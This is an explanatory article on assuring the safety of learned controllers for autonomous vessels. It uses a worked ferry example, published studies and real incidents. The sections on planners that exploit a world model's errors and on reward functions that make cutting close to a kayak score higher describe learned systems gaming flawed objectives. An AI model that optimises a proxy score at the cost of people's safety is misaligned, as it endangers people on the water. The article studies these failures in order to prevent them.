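# Safety assurance for learned controllers on autonomous vessels

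## How a learned controller steers a vessel, and what is at stake

An autonomous vessel is a boat or ship that runs for some or all of a voyage without a person at the helm. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for ships that run to some degree without human action. On most such vessels, a computer steers by control laws that engineers wrote as equations. On some experimental craft, a neural network trained on data or in simulation steers instead. Safety assurance for these learned controllers means establishing, before and during use, that the network will not drive the vessel into people, other craft or structures.

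Few of these vessels operate entirely without people. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), by a vice president at ABS, a classification society that checks ships against technical rules, describes how the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. The non-mandatory MASS Code of May 2026 accompanies this shift. The supervisor may sit ashore in a remote operations centre, from which people watch or steer the vessel. Approval covers a stated operating envelope, meaning the waters, weather, traffic and speeds in which the vessel may run. Inside that envelope, the vessel must still follow the COLREGs, the international rules on giving way and avoiding collisions. For instance, every vessel must keep a proper lookout, and when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way.

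The running example is an invented ferry that is 12 m long, cruises at 2.5 m/s (about 5 knots) and can slow by 0.1 m/s every second. It therefore takes 2.5 / 0.1 = 25 seconds to stop and travels 2.5² / (2 × 0.1) ≈ 31 m in that time, a little over two and a half times its own length. Its size is realistic. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* lists MF Estelle, an electric passenger ferry in Stockholm, as 12.2 m long, with a displacement of 18 tonnes and four 10 kW motors. The speed and braking rate are assumptions.

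### The equations of motion

Engineers who design steering usually ignore bobbing and rolling and treat the vessel as a flat object with three motions: surge (forward and back), sway (sideways) and yaw (turning). Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, use the standard form for a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship. The pose η = (x, y, ψ) holds the north position, the east position and the heading. The velocity ν = (u, v, r) holds the surge speed, the sway speed and the rate of turn, all measured along the vessel's own axes. The first equation links the two:

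dη/dt = R(ψ) ν

The rotation matrix R(ψ) converts forward and sideways velocity into north and east velocity. Written out, the equations are dx/dt = u cos ψ − v sin ψ, dy/dt = u sin ψ + v cos ψ, and dψ/dt = r. They follow from geometry alone, so using them requires no estimation.

The second equation holds the physics:

M dν/dt + C(ν) ν + D(ν) ν = τ + w

The mass matrix M contains the vessel's mass, its resistance to turning, and "added mass", the water that the hull pushes along when it speeds up or slows down. Some of its entries link sway to yaw, because a sideways push on a hull generally turns it too. When a boat turns while moving ahead, inertia tends to carry it in its old direction, which looks from on board like a sideways slide. The Coriolis matrix C(ν) accounts for this. D(ν) is damping, the drag of the water. In the model ship's surge direction, drag has one term proportional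 to speed, one to its square and one to its cube. On the right-hand side, τ is the forces and turning moment from thrusters and rudder, and w is the disturbances from wind, waves and current.

When the ferry runs straight ahead in still water, the C term drops out and the surge equation reduces to mass times acceleration equals thrust minus drag. Slowing an 18-tonne ferry such as Estelle at 0.1 m/s² takes a net backward force of about 1,800 newtons, or somewhat more with the added mass.

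Current needs more careful treatment than a single term w suggests. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compute drag and Coriolis forces from the vessel's velocity relative to the water, which is its own velocity minus the current's. Drag therefore brings a hull to rest relative to the water, not the ground. If the ferry brakes for 25 seconds with a current of 0.3 m/s behind it, the current adds 7.5 m to the 31 m it would otherwise travel, and the ferry is still drifting downstream at the end.

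### Controllers that an engineer can read

A classical autopilot hardly uses these equations. It measures the error between the vessel's intended and actual headings, then sets the rudder by adding the error, the error accumulated over time, and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number. An engineer can write this control law on one line and work out what it will do.

At every step, model predictive control uses the equations of motion to predict where a series of commands would take the vessel over the next stretch of time. It looks for the series that stays closest to a reference track while respecting explicit limits on thrust, speed and distance from obstacles. It then carries out only the first command, measures again and repeats the calculation. As Jiang and colleagues point out, this can be very accurate, but somebody must first measure the vessel's mass and drag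 coefficients and then tune the controller for that hull. The advantage is that every number has a known meaning, so if the ferry overshoots its berth, an engineer can check whether the drag coefficient was wrong.

### World models and policies

A world model, in the sense used here, is a learned model that predicts the next state of the vessel and its surroundings from past observations and a chosen command. In the simplest notation,

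sₜ₊₁ ≈ f(sₜ, aₜ)

where s is the state, a the command and f a neural network. A policy is the learned function that turns the current state or observation into a command to thrusters and rudder: aₜ = π(sₜ). (Many policies output a probability for each possible command, from which the computer draws one.) A learned controller is a world model working with a policy or a planner, or a policy alone.

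*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world and try out actions in them before acting. The paper also stresses that an agent almost never observes the true state and must infer it from partial observations. On the water, what it must infer includes the current under the hull and the intentions of a motorboat's driver. *World Models for Ocean Engineering* (Dokkar, Clua and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test than most: something counts as a world model only if it represents the state of the environment, predicts how that state changes, and supplies the predictions to forecasting, planning or control. The surge-sway-yaw equations inside a model predictive controller would also pass that test.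 The difference in a learned model is that f, the function that predicts the next state, is fitted to data rather than written by engineers.

It also changes what s contains. Many world models compress camera, radar and position data into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning. Dreamer, a widely used family of such models, computes one part of the latent state from the past and draws the other at random from a predicted distribution, so it can represent several possible futures. Repeatedly feeding the model its own outputs produces a rollout, a predicted future in which errors carry over from each step to the next.

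One way to steer with a world model is to add a planner. The planner proposes candidate sequences of commands, rolls each one out in the model and scores the predicted futures, for example by rewarding progress towards the berth and penalising passing close to a kayak. It then executes the start of the best sequence and plans again. This is model predictive control with a learned f. The planner cannot try every sequence, because with one command a second and only three thrust settings, the 25 seconds that the ferry needs to stop already allow 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. Instead, it samples perhaps a few hundred sequences, keeps the best ones and samples again near them. It also cannot save time by shortening the rollouts, because a ten-second rollout would not show the ferry hitting a quay twenty seconds ahead.

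The other way is to train a policy inside the world model. Training starts from recorded states. The policy picks commands, the world model predicts what follows, and a reward function scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring commands become more likely. After many simulated rollouts, the policy maps a state to a command in a single pass. The vessel may then operate without the world model on board, in which case there is no forecast on board to inspect.

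A policy can also train in an ordinary simulator, without a learned world model. Jiang and colleagues trained one on the equations of motion, with randomly varied vessels, for 60 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 69 days of simulated sailing. A second network learned to infer the kind of hull from its recent motion. The team then ran the policy on two real craft of different build without further training. It cut position error by up to 58% compared with learned policies that lacked this adaptation, and came close to a model predictive controller tuned for each craft. The result is impressive for tracking a set path, but we can learn little from it about handling traffic.

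The same work shows that an engineer who uses a learned controller gives up parameters with a clear physical meaning. The simulator describes each vessel with seven physical parameters. The policy network has roughly 35,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, none of which is the drag coefficient, and it receives its estimate of the hull as nine latent numbers. Design choices can also be hard to spot in training settings. The team discounted future reward by a factor of 0.96 per step, which suits a small craft following a nearby track. If the same factor were used for the ferry, a collision 25 seconds ahead would count less than a ten-thousandth as much as one happening now.

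### How far vessels in service use learned control

Public evidence suggests that autonomous vessels make little use of learned controllers so far. Zeabuz, the Norwegian company behind Estelle's autonomy system, divides the work into separate blocks. inVISION's *Smooth Sailing* places machine learning in the first block, where it helps detect objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Motion planning and control is a separate component. Slides by Smogeli of Zeabuz show the same division into sensing, comprehending, planning and acting. They also report a three-week trial in 2022 with 400 crossings and 1,500 passengers. This division is consistent with learned perception and conventional control, but it doesn't show which algorithm runs inside the planning block, and companies seldom publish that.

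People also still oversee the controls. Estelle began service with an operator on board, and Torghatten, the company that runs it, eventually aims to monitor it from shore. RISE's *Rethinking emergency response on autonomous ferries* still treats unmanned operation as a future step. Inspenet's *Swedish Autonomous Ferry Triumphs in Remote Operation Test* reports a test in which staff supervised a crossing from a remote operations centre 700 km away in Trondheim and made manual adjustments on the way.

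Larger ships are developing in a similar way. ABS (2026) is reviewing a concept for very large ore carriers that leaves the bridge unmanned only in specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. Ship Universe's August 2026 trade listing includes computer vision that analyses navigational risk for crews. It also includes a supervised system for steering, speed and collision avoidance that was due for installation on a 21,000-tonne cargo ship around December. Neither entry is evidence that a learned policy controls the rudder.

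Research on marine world models is at an even earlier stage. Dokkar and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and found the models "predominantly pre-deployment": developers train them offline, keep them fixed during evaluation, and have little direct evidence from long periods at sea. Learned control of vessels among the public has mostly yet to happen, so most of the evidence on its safety has to come from simulation, small craft and related fields.

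### Why water is unforgiving

If a car's controller can no longer rely on its sensors, it can brake and stand still. A vessel has no brakes, so it has to reverse its thrust to stop quickly, and larger vessels take longer to stop. Investigators found that the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which hit a merchant ship in February 2025, would have needed almost a mile and a half to stop after halting its engines, according to The Independent's *2 US Navy ships collide in the Caribbean*. Even after stopping, a vessel drifts unless it keeps counteracting wind and current. The controller can't observe the current directly and has to infer it from the way the vessel drifts off course, so it detects the current only after the drift has begun.

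The controller must also avoid other vessels and people in the water. Large ships broadcast their position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but many small boats do not, and a swimmer or a paddleboard shows up poorly on radar, if at all. None of them keeps to a lane, and a harbour ferry meets them where it has the least room, beside quays, under bridges and in narrow channels. Service boats at offshore wind farms work in waves within metres of turbine towers.

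A mistake near a structure can do damage far beyond the vessel. In March 2024 the container ship Dali struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, six people died and the port closed for a prolonged period, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard releases report on Ports and Waterways Safety Act* (2026). The accident shows the damage a ship out of control can do, but it is not evidence about autonomy because the Dali had a crew.

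### Accidents with uncrewed craft

The accidents so far have been smaller. On 23 June 2025, in Channel Islands Harbor in California, a support boat was towing an uncrewed craft out to a US Navy test. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a preliminary investigation, which found that the craft "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The craft then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

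A few weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat ran into the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat hitting a wave just before it rides up over the other. A Reuters investigation, carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, gives the fullest account of the causes. Its only source for them is an anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

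The best documented case is a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it. A 16-foot research craft belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, was holding position about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. Its remote pilot was working from home, and its navigation cameras were off. A 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over it. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the research craft showed about a foot of hull above the water in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass would have returned little radar signal. The recreational boat had neither AIS nor radar switched on, and the law did not require it to. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety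 Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) adds that the craft was set to return to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius, while the pilot monitored it passively. The NTSB judged this monitoring insufficient for waters full of recreational boats.

No published account of these three accidents identifies a learned controller as the cause. The Lake Erie craft was following a simple positional rule, and the reported failures in California concern commands and connections between programs. A vessel steered by a neural network would have the same parts, so it could fail in all the same ways even if the network made no mistakes. In two of the three cases, the craft that was hit was lying still or holding its place, which is the safe response a designer would normally want from a vessel when its controller is uncertain.

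### Four ways to gain confidence

Testing puts the controller through chosen situations, in simulation or on the water, and records how often it fails. Proof uses a mathematical description of the controller and the vessel to show that, within stated bounds, no starting state leads to a forbidden one. In run-time monitoring, a separate program checks during the voyage whether the controller's predictions and the conditions around it stay within stated limits. Human supervision relies on a person, aboard or ashore, to notice trouble and step in while the ferry still has its 31 m of clear water.

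## How a learned world model's predictions go wrong on the water

A planner that steers the ferry using a world model's rollouts needs forecasts that stay accurate for at least the 25 seconds the ferry takes to stop. A model that is accurate one second ahead can still fail over that period because small errors grow during a rollout. Cameras and position sensors also miss some of what moves the hull, especially the current. Conditions on the water may differ from those in the training data, and a planner or policy that searches the model for good outcomes tends to find actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

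### Errors that compound

Let Eₙ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after n steps. To make the next prediction, the model f starts from its own slightly wrong output. Even from the true state, f would miss by some amount, at most e. The wrong starting point adds to the miss: if f turns two states that lie a distance d apart into predictions at most L × d apart, the old error contributes at most L × Eₙ. Together,

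Eₙ₊₁ ≤ L Eₙ + e

The rollout starts from a known state, so E₀ = 0. Then E₁ ≤ e, E₂ ≤ Le + e, E₃ ≤ L²e + Le + e, and after H steps

E_H ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the sum is eH. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound for models that predict probabilities, where L can be the multiplier of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. The bound is tight for linear systems without randomness, so the error in those systems can be as large as the bound allows.

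Suppose the ferry's model predicts in steps of one second, with an error of at most 2 cm per step. After 30 seconds, the bound on the accumulated error is 60 cm if L = 1, 3.3 m if L = 1.1, and 23.6 m if L = 1.2, which is nearly two hull lengths. A test of single-step accuracy could give the same 2 cm in all three cases.

On a real hull, some prediction errors cause others. A position error hardly grows by itself, because in open water a ferry one metre further east moves in much the same way. But a heading error makes the position error grow. At 2.5 m/s, if the predicted heading is off by 3 degrees, the predicted position moves sideways from the true one by 13 cm every second, or about 4 m in half a minute.

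Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot (2026), in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms*, measured how prediction error grew over time for a 16 kg surface craft. The typical position error grew faster than linearly, from 3.8 cm after 10 seconds to 17 cm after 30 and 39 cm after 60. The heading error grew from about 8 to 33 degrees. The test favoured the model, because the team compared its predictions with the same simulator that had supplied its training data.

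The weak point of the bound is e, which must hold for every state and command, whereas a test set covers only recorded ones. The formula shows why errors grow, but it provides a guarantee only if e can be established across the whole operating envelope.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short rollouts among the usual ways to limit error growth, but the ferry takes too long to stop for these to work. Developers can also design the model to keep L low. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the part of Dreamer that carries memory forward, using blocks that rotate the latent numbers and scale them by a capped factor. In simulation, this version beat the standard one on eight of nine control tasks and raised a drone's success at reaching its target from 53.8% to 73.8%. The strongest shrinkage was not always best, because a model that damps its errors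 quickly also loses information that should persist, which for a ferry includes its forward speed and the current under it.

### Causes the sensors do not show

Suppose a current of 0.2 m/s runs across the ferry's path and the model cannot represent it. After 30 seconds the ferry is 0.2 × 30 = 6 m from its predicted position, which is half the length of the hull. In terms of the bound, e is 20 cm per step and L is 1. The error in a single step doesn't look alarming because 20 cm is less than the error of an ordinary satellite position fix.

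Momentum can also be invisible in a single image. A photograph of the ferry gliding at 2.5 m/s looks much like one of the ferry at rest, yet the gliding ferry needs another 31 m to stop. A model that works from images has to infer speed from several frames and the current from motion over a longer period.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowMo-WM*, built a world model around this difference in timescale. (They are a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who trained the hull-adapting policy.) The model receives only overhead images of a simulated boat and the commands sent to its thrusters. A short-history branch reads the last 8 frames and commands and produces zₜ, a list of 112 latent numbers meant to capture the boat's own motion. A long-history branch looks back 32 steps, taking every fourth one, and produces cₜ, just 8 numbers meant to capture slow drift. The model then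 predicts

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + F(zₜ, aₜ) + R(zₜ, aₜ, cₜ) − R(zₜ, aₜ, 0)

The network F models the boat's response to the command aₜ, and the network R models the effect of the drift. The subtraction makes the two R terms cancel when c is zero, leaving only the boat's own dynamics, so the team can switch off the drift correction without changing anything else. A final network turns each z into a position and heading, and the rollout runs for 60 steps.

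The training data consisted of 2,400 episodes of 300 steps each from a two-dimensional simulator. The boats varied in mass, drag, thrust and thruster delay. One boat had two thrusters and had to turn before it could push in a new direction. The other was triangular, with three thrusters, and could push against sideways drift more directly. The currents came from ten families, including still water, uniform flow, vortices and shear, and each current stayed constant through its episode.

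On fresh episodes, the average position error after 60 steps was 0.344. The paper gives no unit for these errors, but the simulated water is 10 units across. The error rose to 0.840 when the drift context was set to zero and to 1.100 when the context came from another episode, so a wrong estimate of the current was worse than no estimate.

The team also trained models of equal size without a separate drift branch, and the best of those had an error of 0.426. The model with the branch had an error of 0.344, a useful 19% reduction. Removing c after training raised the error from 0.344 to 0.840, but that increase overstates the value of modelling drift because the network had learned to rely on c.

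The team then had a planner steer using the model. At every update, the planner ran four rounds of 512 sampled command sequences, each 45 steps long. The tasks were to reach a target, hold station, and follow square and zigzag courses. For comparison, the team ran four hand-designed controllers, all based on line-of-sight guidance, a classical method that points the boat at a spot on its intended track. Each controller made 2,000 attempts with each boat.

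| Controller | Two-thruster boat | Triangular boat |
|---|---|---|
| FlowMo-WM | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Single-frame world model | 91.5% | 94.7% |
| World model with general memory (Dreamer type) | 84.0% | 97.9% |
| Compact short-history world model | 86.2% | 98.8% |
| Hand-designed, basic | 85.4% | 100% |
| Hand-designed, ignores current | 51.1% | 100% |
| Hand-designed, estimates current from recent motion | 91.2% | 100% |
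| Hand-designed, receives the true current | 50.7% | 100% |

On the triangular boat, every hand-designed controller succeeded every time, including the one that ignored the current. Constant correction makes up for a poor forecast when a vessel has enough thrust in every direction. On the two-thruster boat, the learned model beat the best hand-designed controller by about six points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the hand-designed controllers received the boat's exact position, while the learned ones worked from pictures. The controller with perfect knowledge of the current succeeded only 50.7% of the time on that boat, so knowing the current is not enough if the controller uses that knowledge poorly. Success in these tasks meant getting within 0.65 units of a goal, with no traffic to avoid.

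The team fitted linear probes to find out what the latent numbers contain. A probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to match a physical quantity as closely as possible. The probes recovered about two-thirds of the variation in momentum (R² = 0.667), although nobody had trained the model on velocity. They recovered almost none of the variation in the current. But the ablations show that c matters a great deal, so it probably holds information about drift in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. An engineer therefore could not find the fault by comparing the 8 numbers in c with a current meter, and showing them to a supervisor would be of little use.

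The paper acknowledges its limits. Real video would add clutter, changing viewpoints, sensor noise and three-dimensional waves. If the current is stronger than the thrusters, even a perfect forecast will not save the boat. The model also infers the drift only once, at the start of each rollout, and keeps it fixed for all 60 steps. If a ferry came out from behind a pier into the main stream, its forecast would still use the drift inferred in sheltered water, and the shuffled-context result suggests how inaccurate that forecast could be.

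### Water unlike the training data

When a network meets conditions outside its training data, a problem called distribution shift, it extrapolates, and its output may be wrong without looking unusual. Suppose the ferry's model was trained on trips with a clean hull and few passengers, and the ferry now runs full, with weed on its propellers, and slows by only 0.08 m/s every second. Its stopping distance from 2.5 m/s is then 2.5² / (2 × 0.08) ≈ 39 m. A model that still forecasts 31 m predicts that the bow will stop 8 m short of where it actually will.

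One response is to keep the equations of motion and let the network learn only what they miss. Buchholz and colleagues did this for the small surface craft and for an underwater vehicle, both on simulated inspections of an offshore wind farm. Their model predicts

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + Δphysics(sₜ, aₜ) + Δresidual(sₜ, aₜ)

The physics term is one step of the standard equations, and the residual is a neural network's correction. The team argues that the network needs less data this way, and that the physics term keeps the forecast within limits such as the maximum thrust. Because the correction is added to the physics term, the second benefit depends on the correction staying small, so the team penalised large corrections in training. A large correction also helps with diagnosis, because it indicates a condition that the equations describe badly.

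They then moved both vehicles to a second simulator, GazeboSim, which had not been used in training. Among other differences, the surface craft's thrusters had a response time of 0.55 seconds instead of 0.15. On the ferry, an extra 0.4 seconds of delay at 2.5 m/s would add about a metre to the stopping distance. Forecasts for the surface craft were off by 1.84 m after 60 seconds. Retraining only the residual network on 250,000 steps from the new simulator took under three minutes and reduced the error to 0.57 m.

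For navigation, a language model proposed the order of moves, such as forward, turn, forward, and an optimiser used the world model to set how long each should last. In the original simulator, this reached every goal without a collision. In GazeboSim, the surface craft still hit nothing, but it finished within a metre of its goal in only 20% of trials and missed by about 1.5 m on average. Without the world model, it averaged 4.6 collisions and missed by almost 9 m. The world model therefore helps, but an average miss of 1.5 m is large for a service boat beside a turbine tower. The team has not yet run either vehicle in real water.

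Another way to use the equations is to train a network with a penalty for violating them. Amer, Felsager and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling of Underwater Vehicles using Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Control*, found that this improved long forecasts for a simulated underwater vehicle, compared with a network trained without the equations. *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026), which concerns ships' power use, describes such networks as "extremely hard to train" and poor at following abrupt changes in noisy operating data. It presents the residual approach as a promising alternative.

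For a vessel near people, the residual approach seems the better default, mainly because an engineer can remove the network and still have a usable model. The network can also learn from real motion. *Marinarium* (2026) used motion-capture cameras in a test facility to record a real underwater vehicle, then trained a network on the difference between the vehicle's actual and simulated velocities. But a residual network extrapolates no better than any other network, and it can't correct for a current that its inputs don't reflect.

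### Planners and policies that exploit the model

The errors described so far arise by accident. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for plans with good predicted outcomes, and a plan can look good either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the planner compares 300 ways of approaching a berth, and the model forecasts 299 of them correctly. For the other, a late burst of full reverse, the model wrongly predicts that the ferry will stop in 15 m. That plan looks fast and safe, so the planner chooses it. The model is wrong about only one candidate in 300, but that is the one the ferry carries out. This is called model exploitation, and searching more candidates can make it more likely, since each one is another chance for an error that makes a bad plan look good.

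*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how further planning can make a plan worse, using published world models in simulated tasks unrelated to the sea. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner refined its plan over repeated rounds of search, and the team executed the plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

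The model's own predictions could not identify the bad plans either, since the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than a coin toss. Limiting commands to the range seen in training helped in some tasks but not in others, because commands within that range can still form a sequence that the model gets wrong. Adding a small network that infers from the predicted states which commands should have produced them did help. Penalising plans whose actual commands differed from the inferred ones raised success in the door task from 39% to 76%. The team traced the failures in that task to position labels in the training data that did not match the images. A ferry's logs could easily have the same defect if the clocks of the camera and the position receiver are out of sync.

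In the wind-farm study, the planner recalculated the rest of an underwater vehicle's route from its measured position after each move. Once the vehicle had drifted into unfamiliar states, the model sometimes predicted that a much shorter plan would reach the goal, and the optimiser selected that plan. The team added a rule that rejects any new plan lasting less than half as long as the old one. On a tight slalom simulated in GazeboSim, the vehicle reached the goal in every trial with the rule and in 10% of trials without it. A modest improvement in the model's accuracy would probably have helped less than this simple check.

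Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a world model used in planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that developers usually average the error over recorded journeys, while a planner has to rank untried commands correctly. A harbour log contains thousands of normal approaches but probably very few emergency stops beside a kayak.

A policy trained inside a world model faces the same hazard. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models that five agents had used to learn the video game. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each model, then tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. For one agent, the score fell from 18.7 with the original policy to −21.0 with the new one, which lost every point. For another, it fell from 19.7 to −9.6. In the models' predicted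 frames, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

The results come from one training run per agent, and exploitation may not fully explain them. The authors suggest that the original agents coped because fresh experience kept correcting the model near the policy's current behavior, but their own tests only partly supported this. Even so, good steering in trials is not evidence that a controller's world model is sound. Small objects such as the ball may be at risk because they cover few pixels, so losing one barely changes the average image error. The same is true of a swimmer's head. Giving the ball extra weight during training helped four of the five models, but this required knowing in advance that the ball mattered.

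### Learning during the voyage

If the water differs from the training data, an obvious remedy is to let the model keep learning, but marine developers have barely started doing this. Dokkar and colleagues found in their review that marine world models were mostly not yet deployed, and they found little direct evidence of models recalibrating themselves at sea. They advise treating strong results from land robots and driving as a reason to try a method on the water, not as proof that it works there. Their searches relied on the term "world model", so they may have missed experience that ship engineers publish under other names.

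The best-known recent method is AdaJEPA (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026). The agent plans, carries out the first few commands and compares the predicted result with what it observes. It then slightly adjusts the last layers of its networks to reduce the difference, and plans again. It returns to the original weights at the start of each new task. In simulated pushing and maze tasks, this nearly doubled success with objects that were new to the model.

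Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, examined what the adjustment changes. They reset a simulator to the same state before each of nine different commands and compared the prediction errors. Much of the error was an offset common to all nine, and correcting this offset alone recovered 91% of AdaJEPA's gain. An unmodelled current would produce much the same pattern on the ferry. The 30-second forecast is 6 m off in the same direction whatever the command, so when the planner brings the predicted ferry to the berth, the real one ends up 6 m downstream.

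Offsets can change from one task to the next, though. When Niu and colleagues carried a correction over unchanged from the previous task, the success rate was about 26 points lower than with a newly fitted correction, and also lower than with no correction. Suppose the ferry's model learns a drift of 0.2 m/s on the ebb tide and keeps correcting for it after the tide turns and the drift reverses. Its forecast will be wrong by 0.4 m/s, or 12 m in 30 seconds, twice the error of a model that had learned nothing. Resetting the correction at the start of every crossing would help, unless the current changes partway across.

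A faulty sensor is more dangerous, because the update treats the sensor's readings as correct. Suppose reflections under a bridge make the ferry's position fix creep sideways at 0.2 m/s while the ferry runs straight. The model adjusts until it predicts the creep. The planner then steers against a current that does not exist and takes the ferry towards the bridge pier. The adjustment also removes the difference between prediction and measurement that a run-time monitor could otherwise have used to raise an alarm.

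Dokkar and colleagues warn of this risk. They say a marine model should learn only when its uncertainty allows, with limits on how far its weights may move and a way to restore the earlier ones. They also want independent safety supervision and reports of how often adaptation fails, not just its average success. Wang and colleagues found that adaptation helped with blurred and noisy images. But a drifting position fix, unlike random noise, has a steady direction that a model can learn.

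## How a learned policy fails, and what trials on the water have shown

Even with a perfect world model, the ferry's policy could steer it into a kayak. Engineers train a policy to score well on a reward function they wrote, in encounters they chose to simulate, among boats that move as they programmed them to. The policy's commands then go to real thrusters, which respond late. Several teams have run learned policies on real vessels, and their trials show that engineers can largely correct for the thruster delay. The trials show much less about problems with the reward function, the choice of encounters or the simulated behavior of other boats.

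### A reward that favours cutting close

A reward function combines everything the designers care about into one number, so it determines how much safety can be traded for progress. Suppose a kayak is crossing ahead of a ferry. The ferry can pass in front of the kayak and reach the berth in 60 seconds, or slow down to let the kayak pass and arrive in 80. The designers give 100 points for arriving, subtract 1 point for every second and subtract 1,000 for a collision. Passing in front causes a collision once in 100 times, and giving way almost never does.

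| | Pass in front | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +100 | +100 |
| Time | −60 | −80 |
| Collision (chance × 1,000) | −10 | 0 |
| Expected score | +30 | +20 |

Cutting close scores 10 points more, so the risk is worth taking under this reward. Better predictions would not change this, because the 1% risk estimate is already accurate.

A larger collision penalty reduces the risk the policy will accept but doesn't eliminate it. The 20 seconds saved are worth 20 points, so passing in front scores higher on average whenever the chance of a collision is below 20 divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 10,000, that threshold is 1 in 500. A ferry that took a risk just under the threshold ten times a day would hit a kayak about once every 50 days.

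Published penalties for a collision vary widely. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses 10,000, while *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) uses 50. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023) gives 3 points for reaching a waypoint and, for a collision, deducts 3 at the end of the run plus 0.25 for every step the collision lasts, which can add up to 375. The other terms in these rewards have different scales, so 10,000 is not necessarily stricter than 50. To know how much risk the policy will take, an assessor would have to compare the penalty with the reward for saving time.

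Designers can't just make the collision penalty very large, either. Early in training, when most attempts to cross end badly, staying at the berth would then score best, and the policy might never learn to cross. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a small boat to catch floating bottles. They found that training often failed or produced unwanted behaviour unless the secondary penalties were about ten times smaller than the rewards for progress. Those penalties were for things such as energy use, and the boat had nothing to collide with, but a collision penalty competes with progress in the same way.

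Traffic rules are even harder to express as points. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) trained a policy to steer a simulated 320 m tanker. Its reward has five terms: progress, heading towards the goal, collision risk, COLREGs and comfort, which discourages needless steering. They chose the weights by trying different combinations. The COLREGs term subtracts a point at every step in which the tanker turns to port while another ship approaches head-on or crosses from starboard. A tanker that holds its course when it should give way loses nothing under this term, and only the collision-risk term discourages it from doing so.

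Timing is also a problem, because it may not be clear whether a vessel followed a rule until the encounter is over. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) notes that rewarding compliance at the end of the voyage makes the rules much harder to learn, because the feedback comes long after the commands that earned it. The method therefore checks compliance repeatedly during the voyage, with a fixed delay. Even then, the reward only discourages violations, and a proof is still needed to guarantee compliance.

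### Encounters that training leaves out

Waltz and Okhrin trained their policy for ten million steps of three seconds each, or about 347 days of simulated sailing. The simulation had no wind, waves or current, and the tanker met at most three other ships at a time. They placed the other ships in positions that would threaten the tanker, and let each run continue after a collision so that the training would include more bad outcomes. This approach is sensible, but it covers only the kinds of encounter that somebody thought to include.

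Training on encounters at their natural frequencies would be worse. Suppose a swimmer crosses the ferry's path once in 10,000 crossings, and the simulator reproduces this rate. There is then a 61% chance that no swimmer appears in 5,000 training crossings. In falsification, a program searches for encounters in which the policy breaks a rule, and the policy then trains on them. This is only a partial solution, because the search can't find encounters that the simulator can't produce.

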